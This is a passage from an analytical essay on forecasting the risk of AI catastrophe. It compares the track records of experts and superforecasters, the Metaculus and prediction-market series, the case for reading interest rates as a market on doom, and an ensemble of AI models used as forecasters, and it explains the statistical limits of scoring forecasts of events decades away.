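for the superforecasters. The ratio is about 17 to 1 in the experts' favour. The same figure comes from the logarithmic score, which gives the experts a total penalty of 3.76 and the superforecasters 6.61. The difference, 2.85, is the natural logarithm of 17. Adding the olympiad result would raise the ratio to about 65 to 1.

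But the results weren't independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and the same models did better on all three tests. Someone who misjudged the general pace of progress was therefore likely to be wrong about all three.

To see how much this matters, suppose both groups agreed that each result had a 90% chance if progress was fast and a 5% chance if it was slow, and disagreed only about how likely fast progress was. The experts' average of 30% across the three results implies a 29% chance of fast progress, and the superforecasters' average of 12% implies an 8% chance. The probability of all three results is then about 21% for the experts and 6% for the superforecasters, so the ratio falls to about 3.5 to 1. An observer who was undecided about which group understood AI progress better would now give the experts a 78% chance of being that group, instead of 95%.

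The 90% and 5% are invented, but any model with one dominant cause gives a similar answer, because three results with a single cause provide little more evidence than one. The evidence still favours the experts, but it is too weak to settle much alone, and it concerns the speed of AI progress rather than its dangers.

### Forecasts of AI progress up to 2026

An earlier experiment suggests that some groups learn faster than others. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores, including scores on MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers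 had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and also found that superforecasters were further behind than AI experts. The table gives some of the forecasts, including one from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
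| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

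Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, although events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the 2023 survey had put the same achievement in 2050. The researchers' date had therefore moved four years in the wrong direction between the surveys, though different people answered each time.

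A median 28 years too late is a somewhat smaller error than it sounds. A researcher whose median was 2054, and who thought the chance was the same every year, would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Todd's forecast was little better, at 7% by December 2027. Murphy and colleagues' expert panel was asked an easier question in 2025, whether AI would solve such a problem or help substantially. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, or roughly 6% a year if the chance was the same every year. The solution should have surprised all of these people, but none of them had called it impossible.

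Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison. They were too optimistic, but a listener who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions about AI by September 2026 and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists becoming obsolete. The apparent disagreement with Todd may arise because the site selects the most prominent predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near success. Neither source gives the leaders a Brier score, because people who predict that something will happen by a certain year usually don't give a probability.

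Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the speed-up didn't last. Todd also misread early benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved. Forecasters can therefore learn from resolved questions within a year or so, at least on the subject they got wrong.

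### Were the worried forecasters more accurate?

If people who expect an AI catastrophe understand AI better than others do, they should do well on questions that resolve sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

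| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified score (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld score (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench score (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

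These forecasters were close on most benchmarks. Their FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, and better than the one Todd made several months later with more information. But they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

No comparable group of sceptics answered the same questions, so the group's results can't show that worried people forecast better. Within the group, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason for the similar accuracy may be that people with later dates don't always expect slower progress on benchmarks. Some expect the same scores but think they mean less for the real world.

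### From capability to catastrophe

A sceptic's estimate of the risk is roughly the probability that powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. A sceptic who has repeatedly underestimated AI progress should raise the first probability. The higher that probability already was, the less this can raise the risk estimate.

The sceptics of 2023 gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their estimate was low almost entirely because they thought catastrophe was unlikely even if powerful AI arrived, and scores on mathematics tests are not direct evidence about that.

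The effect is larger for nearer deadlines. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, and experts gave 9%. If a superforecaster now says 30%, the part of their estimated risk before 2030 that depends on such AI should be 30 times higher. Even if all of the superforecasters' 0.0001% chance of extinction by 2030 depended on it, that chance would rise only to 0.003%.

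Many sceptics assume that the world changes slowly, and they used that assumption to forecast both AI progress and AI catastrophe. People who think sceptics should raise their estimates of catastrophe further also argue that if the assumption has failed for progress, it deserves less trust for catastrophe. Faster progress may also leave less time to make AI safe, as the 2026 expert panel expected, which would raise the probability of catastrophe.

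The reply is that capability and harm are separate steps, and that the assumption of slow change has held up well for harm. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The worried forecasters in Epoch AI's survey were least accurate on revenue and public concern, which depend on society's response to AI as well as on what AI can do. They erred in opposite directions on those two questions, so the record doesn't show that society always reacts more slowly than the technology improves.

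How far the first argument should move sceptics depends on how much they already doubted their assumption that change will be slow. Suppose two sceptics each put the risk at 0.1% if change is slow and 10% if it isn't, and both think the AI results are 3.5 times as likely if it isn't. If the first had given a 10% chance that the assumption was wrong, their overall risk estimate should rise from 1.1% to 2.9%. If the second had given that only a 0.2% chance, their estimate should rise from 0.12% to 0.17%. Moving the second sceptic much further would require evidence about harm itself.

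Some resolved questions come a little closer to that. The same 421 forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. They gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. Many had doubted that a model could give people with only basic training meaningful help with such weapons.

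This surprise is about danger, so it should count for more than a surprise about mathematics, but it is still about what models can do. For a catastrophe to follow, someone would also have to use that help, get past the safeguards and kill people on a vast scale. A sceptic may have good reasons to think each of those unlikely.

### What is known about forecasts decades ahead

Carlsmith's own estimate is well above the superforecasters'. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he asks how far to defer to their numbers when their record on long-range questions is less proven. There is very little evidence about how well long-range forecasts do. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, the data needed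 to check others no longer existed, and forecasters had rarely given probabilities.

The best exception is a small study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

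| Average Brier score | Experts on the topic | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not forecasts about borders. The proliferation experts also did better than a rule that gave every country the true average rate, which nobody could have known in advance. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters, so they weren't simply raising false alarms.

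Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, and being a specialist may or may not help. We can't tell from the study which kind of question AI catastrophe resembles. It had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. On that scale, a sceptic at 0.12% and a worried colleague at 4% would both have answered zero.

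The 1997 group also forecast a true catastrophe, the use of nuclear weapons in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war had occurred by 2022, so the experts, who had given lower probabilities, scored better. But their forecasts for periods that haven't ended are almost the same as everyone else's. We can't use their better record to decide whether the risk by 2097 is high or low, just as we can't use the accuracy of the 2022 tournament's participants to decide whose forecast for 2100 to believe.

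The experts' forecasts for ten years and for a century are more consistent with each other than the others' are. A 5% risk per decade comes to 40% over a century, which matches the experts' forecast. A 13% risk per decade comes to 75%, far above the 42% that the others gave. These are group averages, so the comparison is rough. Tetlock and colleagues found the same tendency in the questions about countries. Most people raised their forecasts too little as the period grew longer, and the proliferation experts came closest to adding up the risk correctly. Sceptics and pessimists about AI could check their own forecasts for this mistake today.

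The experts' actual Brier score for nuclear war was 0.01, better than the others' 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, and the experts then did worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Until a rare disaster happens, the people who thought it least likely will usually look most accurate. Each year without an AI catastrophe will improve the sceptics' score in the same way.

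### Do accurate forecasters make small, frequent changes?

The way people change their forecasts may show who is worth listening to, even if we can't score them on the main question. Atanasov and colleagues tested this on 515 people who forecast 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They grouped the forecasters by the frequency and size of their updates. The table shows their Brier scores, converted to the scale on which always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

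| | Frequent updates | Infrequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Small updates | 0.146 | 0.197 |
| Large updates | 0.187 | 0.216 |

People who made small, frequent updates were the most accurate, with the best calibration and discrimination. Those who made small updates had started with better forecasts and had less to correct, while frequent updaters started no better than others but improved more over time. People who kept re-entering the same number tended to be less accurate.

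When Atanasov and colleagues artificially shrank everyone's updates by up to 30%, the Brier scores of the final forecasts got worse by as much as 4%. Enlarging the updates by 20% to 30% improved the scores by 0.3%. Small updates are a sign of a good first forecast, but someone whose first forecast was bad needs a large update, so forecasters should not aim to make their updates smaller.

This gives some reason to be suspicious of a forecaster whose probability of AI catastrophe swings between 10% and 60%, and of one who has repeated the same number since 2022 without reconsidering it. But the median question in the study lasted 81 days, soon enough for people to learn from the answer. A forecast for 2100 may go years without any evidence that should change it much.

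Atanasov and colleagues measured updates in percentage points, which also favours sceptics because even a tenfold change in their odds looks tiny. Anyone using updating habits to judge AI forecasters should measure updates in log-odds as well, but nobody has yet shown that the link between updating habits and accuracy holds on that scale for very small probabilities.

### How many questions it takes

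Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of many independent events, and a critic says the true rate is 20%. How many events do we need to observe before we can tell who is right?

With 50 events, the forecaster expects 2.5 to happen (5%) and the critic expects 10 (20%). We could side with the critic if six or more happen. We would then have a 3.8% chance of wrongly siding with the critic if the forecaster is right, and a 4.8% chance of wrongly siding with the forecaster if the critic is right. With fewer than 50 events, no cut-off keeps both errors below 5%. If we were willing to wrongly side with the forecaster about one time in five when the critic is right, 27 events would be enough, with a cut-off of four.

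Fifty questions sounds manageable, since the tournament had 38 answers within three years. But few of those were about AI, and the ones that were had a common cause. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions tell us about as much as

n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 50 questions are worth about 8.5, and no number of questions is ever worth more than 10. Researchers would need correlations well below 0.02 to get the equivalent of 50 independent questions from a set of any practical size.

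Adding questions about epidemics, wars and elections could make the set of questions closer to independent, but a good score on those would be weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics, but they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

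## Prediction markets and automated forecasts as a running record

A question on a forecasting website stays open until its deadline, and anyone can change their answer on any day, whereas people answer a survey only when someone sends them one. The question's wording stays fixed and the site records the group's forecast over time, so researchers get a dated record at almost no cost.

An aggregate series doesn't show who changed their mind. The main figure on Metaculus is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It can rise because people revised their forecasts, because people who are more worried joined, or because less worried people stopped updating theirs. A market price shows even less about individuals because it comes from the latest trades, so someone who disagrees with the price but doesn't bet has no effect on it.

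### The Metaculus record

The longest-running question is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which had about 1,700 forecasters by November 2025. In October 2018 another user, Tamay, started the Ragnarök question series with *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018). The series defines a catastrophe as a population fall of at least 10% within five years, and a near-extinction as a catastrophe that also reduces the population by at least 95% within 25 years.

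Metaculus also calculates a forecast that gives more weight to people with better track records. Tamay (2021) published these skill-weighted forecasts in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* and later updated them. The other rows in the table are ordinary community medians.

| Question | Values | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction before 2100, any cause | 2% (March 2024), 1% (November 2025), 2% (August 2026) | No clear change |
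| Catastrophe before 2100, any cause | 24% (May 2021), 36% (March 2024), 30% (October 2024), 35% (November 2025) | Closer than in 2021, little change since 2024 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, skill-weighted | 3.06% (June 2022), 6.16% (September 2023) | Closer |
| Near-extinction from AI by 2100, skill-weighted | 1.56% (June 2022), 3.39% (September 2023) | Closer |
| Near-extinction, if an AI catastrophe occurs | 57% (230 forecasters), 45% (241 forecasters), 22% (August 2025) | Further |
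| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people before 2100 | 1% (44 forecasters), 2% (76 forecasters, October 2025) | Slightly closer |
| Humans extinct five years after artificial general intelligence | 1% (70 forecasters), 2% (142 forecasters, October 2025) | Slightly closer |

The clearest change is that the skill-weighted forecasts for AI doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The log-odds of AI catastrophe rose by 0.73 and those of near-extinction from AI by 0.79. The forecasters did not become more pessimistic about every risk. Tamay reports that over the same period, their forecast for engineered diseases fell from 2.21% to 1.52%, while their forecast for nuclear war rose from 1.87% to 2.86%.

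The changes from 1% to 2% are much weaker evidence, because the site rounds to whole percentages and the real rise may have been from 1.4% to 1.6%.

The conditional question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) moved furthest. Its median dropped by 12 points while only eleven people joined. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 13% to 86%, so few people were near the median and a small change in the group could move it a long way. The later fall to 22% could have happened without forecasters lowering their probability of near-extinction. In September 2023, the skill-weighted figures implied that 55% of AI catastrophes would be near-extinctions. If forecasters had then raised the probability of any AI catastrophe from 6.16% to 15.4% because they thought smaller ones were more likely, the same 3.39% chance of near-extinction would be 22% of the total.

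The median can also be near zero when a minority of forecasters give high probabilities. When the median forecast in Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* was 1%, the mean was 19.1%. That mean would result if about nine of the 44 forecasters said 90% and everyone else said 1%. Metaculus' question on artificial general intelligence, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, had a similar gap, with a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%.

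The way of combining forecasts matters as much as the year. At one point the community medians in the Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance of near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, while the skill-weighted forecasts implied 3.66%. Comparing the first figure from one year with the second from another would suggest a large change of opinion that never happened. In March 2026, the Metaculus mean for near or full extinction by 2100 was 5%, including about three percentage points from AI. That is close to the skill-weighted 3.39% of 2023, but comparing a mean with a skill-weighted forecast can't establish whether opinion held steady.

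Different questions also attract different people. In autumn 2025, forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive and a 1% chance that humanity would go extinct from any cause. The more likely reason for the gap is that 76 people answered the first question and 1,700 answered the second, though both forecasts could be right if a few thousand people survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites a Metaculus median of 2032 for AI that can do all economically valuable work. So the typical Metaculus forecaster, like the sceptics of 2023, seems to expect very powerful AI and to think that humanity will probably survive it.

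### Do forecasters have a reason to be accurate?

Metaculus awards points for accurate forecasts, but on these questions it won't award them until 2100. In a half-joking comment on the extinction question, a user advises everyone to enter the lowest possible number, since nobody will be around to score the forecast if humanity dies out. In the discussion under Tamay's post, a commenter called Pablo replies that the trick isn't worth the trouble. He puts the chance that Metaculus exists in 2100 at 6%, the chance that the forecaster is alive at 1%, and the chance that the forecaster still cares at perhaps 15%, which together come to about one in 10,000. By the same reasoning, forecasters have little prospect of enjoying any points they earn for accuracy, so these forecasts depend on people's goodwill and curiosity.

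A series that moves a lot does not show that a crowd is learning, either. On resolved Metaculus questions, movement in the second half of a question's life correlates at about 0.26 with the Brier score, so forecasts that moved more tended to be less accurate. Rational updating would also produce a positive correlation, because a forecast of 50% should both move more and miss by more than a forecast of 2%. For a rational forecast of probability p, the expected movement and the expected Brier score are both p(1−p). Surprising news also causes both large movements and large errors, so the correlation does not show that updating does harm. A series on a question about 2100 may hardly move just because little relevant news has arrived or few people have revisited the question.

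### Why a market on extinction gets the price wrong

Traders have a financial reason to be accurate on most questions, but not on whether AI will cause human extinction. Suppose an exchange sells one contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by a deadline, and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them must pay, so their prices add up to $1.

Someone who buys the extinction contract and holds it to the end can't collect. The only way to profit is to sell it earlier to someone even more worried. The survival contract does pay, but the buyer has to wait. If savings earn 4% a year, a trader who is certain that humanity will survive the next four years should pay at most

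$1 / 1.04⁴ = 85.5 cents

for it. That trader has no reason to push the price of extinction below 14.5 cents. A market showing a 14% chance of extinction by the end of 2030 could therefore consist entirely of people who think the chance is zero.

| Deadline, seen from the end of 2026 | Most a certain optimist should pay for survival | Extinction price below which the optimist won't bet |
|---|---|---|
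| End of 2027 | 96.2 cents | 3.8% |
| End of 2030 | 85.5 cents | 14.5% |
| End of 2050 | 39.0 cents | 61.0% |
| End of 2100 | 5.5 cents | 94.5% |

Between zero and these limits, neither buyers nor sellers have a good reason to trade, so the price can stay at the level of the last trade. The limit for 2030 also falls from 14.5% to 3.8% over the three years to the end of 2029, so a price near the limit would move away from 50% even if no trader changed their mind.

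An exchange can compensate traders for a long wait by paying interest on their money, but nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction. A contract on the death of 10% of humanity reduces this problem because most traders would survive, although the exchange might no longer be operating.

Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied a large set of transaction prices from real markets in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013). They found that prices were reasonably well calibrated close to the deadline. Further away, prices were too close to 50%, too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Traders could profit from correcting these prices only if they didn't mind waiting for their money. This matters for measuring whether forecasters become less extreme, because some of the moderation in market prices exists from the start because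 the deadline is far away, and it tends to disappear as the deadline approaches.

Manifold, a website where people trade with play money, avoids the legal and financial barriers to such markets. But traders there still have to tie up their play money, and many questions attract hardly any trading. Prices in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a set of markets on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, ranged from 4% to 66% depending on the condition, after trades worth only 230 units of play money. The prices come in pairs that can be checked against each other:

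| Condition | Price if it happens | Price if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| An AI system is shut down for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |

The overall probability has to lie between the two prices in each row. It can be at most 13% according to the revenue row and at least 13% according to the shutdown row, so only 13% fits both. For that to be right, traders would have to be certain that revenue will keep doubling and that nobody will shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050. It's much more likely that nobody bothered to make the prices consistent, so a researcher couldn't usefully track them from year to year as a record of beliefs.

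Another market on the site, *If humanity survives to 2100*, pays only if humanity survives, which avoids the problem that traders can't collect winnings after extinction. Its creator promises to poll experts in 2100 on the probability that people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The first commenter asked what happens if the creator has died by then. The price stood at 38% after trades worth 388 units.

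### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether unaligned AI would end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, so Yudkowsky could spend the money before the world ended if he was right. If he is wrong, he must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

It is tempting to read the bet as a statement that Yudkowsky's probability was above 50%. If he valued spending in 2030 as much as spending in 2017, he would come out ahead on average only if the chance of doom was more than half. But most people prefer to have money sooner. If he discounted later spending by 2% a year, the break-even probability drops to 35%, because

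1 − 1.02¹³ / 2 = 35%.

If he discounted it by 5.5% a year, the break-even probability would be zero, and the bet would be an ordinary loan. Yudkowsky also joked that he hoped to use Caplan's habit of winning bets.

Caplan's willingness to bet is equally weak evidence of how likely he thought doom was. He receives about 5.5% a year above inflation if the world survives. An inflation-protected government bond paid under 1% at the time and would also be worthless if the world ended. If he wanted to save the $100 anyway and trusted Yudkowsky to pay, the bet was the better investment whatever probability he gave to doom.

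The terms haven't changed since 2017, so the bet can't show whether either man has changed his mind. A pessimist who publicly offered new terms every January would produce a more useful record, especially if the sums were large enough that losing would hurt.

### Interest rates as a market on doom

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that a much larger market already exists. Their essay is called *AGI and the EMH*, after artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. If people expect to die soon, they have less reason to save. If they expect AI to make everyone rich, they also have less reason to save, because they will have plenty later. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. A standard approximation for the interest rate after inflation is

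r = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer.

Long-term interest rates were low, so Chow and his colleagues concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within the next 30 years. Unlike an extinction contract, this market lets pessimists benefit before any extinction happens, by borrowing and spending.

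A 50% chance of extinction by the end of 2050, spread evenly from the end of 2026, is 2.8% a year and would add 2.8 percentage points to interest rates, which bond traders would notice. The human expert panel's forecast of catastrophe by 2030 comes to about 0.07% a year. Even if every such catastrophe were an extinction, it would add 0.07 points, far too little to separate from ordinary movements in rates. Low rates are evidence that most investors don't share the highest forecasts, but they can't help us choose between a sceptic's forecast and a moderately worried expert's.

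Growth has a much larger effect on interest rates. Growiec and Prettner think output growth could approach 20–30% a year once AI can do all economically valuable work. With γ at 1, that would add 20 percentage points or more to interest rates. So if rates rose, investors would more likely be expecting a boom than expecting to die.

Critics dispute several steps in the argument. Investors may not have thought seriously about AI, and those who have can't easily correct everyone else's mistake. An investor who expects catastrophe and bets on rising rates profits only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the money. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. Governments, pension funds and central banks also move rates, for other reasons.

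In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, the drop means that investors came to expect slower growth or saw less chance of extreme outcomes such as extinction and unlimited abundance. During part of the same period, Metaculus forecasters roughly doubled their estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. The two records may have moved in opposite directions, but yields reflect so many expectations that we can't tell from them whether investors' fear of extinction rose or fell.

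### AI models as forecasters

The Automated AI Risk Outlook, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, avoids several of these problems by using AI models. They can answer hundreds of questions a week without getting bored, and they don't need payment for forecasts that can't be scored until 2100. The project repeats its forecasts weekly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). Each model searches the web, then gives a probability with a short explanation and its main sources.

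The ensemble consists of the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The headline forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
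|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

A catastrophe again means the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. The models' probabilities of AI catastrophe are higher than those of the human expert panel, which gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. AI also accounts for about 71% of the total catastrophe risk by 2050 in the models' forecasts, compared with 48% in the panel's.

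The Forecasting Research Institute reports that individual models' forecasts for the period up to 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a factor of 5.3 in odds. The median of the four forecasts was 6%, so the middle two must add up to 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is the outlier. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be, because companies train their models on much of the same text and two of the three must come from the same company.

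The forecasts for different dates can be used to test the series later. They imply a yearly risk of 0.01% for the first year, about 0.14% from then until the end of 2030, 0.29% until 2050 and 0.14% for the rest of the century. If the risk in the second period is spread evenly and nothing unexpected happens, the forecast for "within 12 months" should be around 0.14% by September 2027. The earlier forecasts already imply this fourteenfold rise, but a reader who looked only at the 12-month question would think the models had raised their estimate of the risk. If the figure is still 0.01%, either the models have lowered their estimate or their forecasts were never consistent.

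A second test will be possible on March 10, 2027. The models' median forecast for the top score on the capabilities index on that date was 176. Each model also forecast the risk by 2030 on the assumption that the score would reach that model's 75th percentile forecast. This assumption multiplied the median risk by 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. If capabilities do advance that fast, the same models should raise their risk forecasts by roughly that much, unless other news suggests lower risk.

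### What parity with superforecasters means

The institute takes the models seriously mainly because of their record on ForecastBench. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had statistically matched superforecasters there. On questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that a few top human superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the machines. The models had caught up quickly. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

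The Forecasting Research Institute could not rule out equal accuracy between the superforecasters and the three companies' systems (p = 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the other two), but that does not prove equal skill. The human forecasts all came from a single round in July 2024. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the newest models and those superforecasters answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

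Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the people in that round worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* cites evidence that superforecasters do better in teams. The objection is fair, though the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

Copying market prices is a more serious problem for forecasts of catastrophe. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price shown. None was significantly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

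Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own test runs with and without the price. Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Method | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| AI models without the market price | 51.5 |
| AI models with the market price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

These test runs understate what AI can do because the models lacked the tools and added searches that the best systems have. They do show how much a good market price helps the models forecast, but AI catastrophe has no such price. The models can instead find human forecasts on the web, including those from the institute's own panel. If the models' forecasts move closer to the panel's next year, the models may simply have retrieved the panel's report.

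Parity justifies treating a leading AI system as roughly equal to an individual superforecaster on short-range questions like those in the benchmark. It gives little reason to trust the system's forecasts of AI catastrophe, because superforecasters haven't shown any skill at forecasting such events either. The systems that reached parity also aren't the four models in the ensemble, though those models may be just as good. And similar skill on short-range questions doesn't lead to similar forecasts for 2100. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance by then. The ensemble's forecast is 12.3%, almost the same as the AI experts' 12%.

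### When the models change

The ensemble consists of the highest-scoring eligible models, so its membership will change whenever companies release better ones. Human panels also lose members, but they rarely lose half of them in a month.

Suppose the four forecasts for 2050 are 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, which fits the published median and range. If a new model that forecasts 2% replaces the one at 7.5%, the median falls from 6% to 3.5%. The reported risk would nearly halve, even though the three remaining models' forecasts had not changed. A company could cause the same change by accident if it trained its next model to discuss the dangers of AI more calmly.

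Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, two years after their last forecast. The score fell because the pool of questions used to set the scale had become harder.

Researchers can correct for a change of models by running the old and new ones side by side before switching. If the old ensemble gives 6% and the new one gives 3.5% on the same day, the difference of 0.57 in log-odds comes from the change of models, and researchers can subtract it when they join the two series. Several weeks of overlap would be better than one day, because a model's answer can vary between runs. Asking the same model the same question ten times in one afternoon would measure this variation.

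Keeping one model in use for as long as its developer allows would also help. With web access, its forecasts could still reflect new accidents, laws and discoveries while its training stayed the same. A newer model may produce better forecasts from the same events, but after a switch, a change in the series would reflect both the news and the different model. Companies eventually withdraw old models, so any period in which the old and new models forecast the same questions has to come before then.

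## Scoring forecasts of events decades away

Suppose that at the end of 2026 one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, another puts it at 0.12%, and both think the risk is the same every year. The first person's forecast implies that the next eight years will pass without a catastrophe with probability

0.80^(8/74) = 97.6%,

and the second person's implies 99.99%. The ratio is 1.024, so eight quiet years would shift the odds between them by only about 2%. An observer who started out undecided would then give the second person a 50.6% chance of being right. If the risks stayed constant, the observer would need about 980 quiet years to become 95% sure.

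A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it might leave nobody to score the forecasts, and a single event can't show how well calibrated anyone is.

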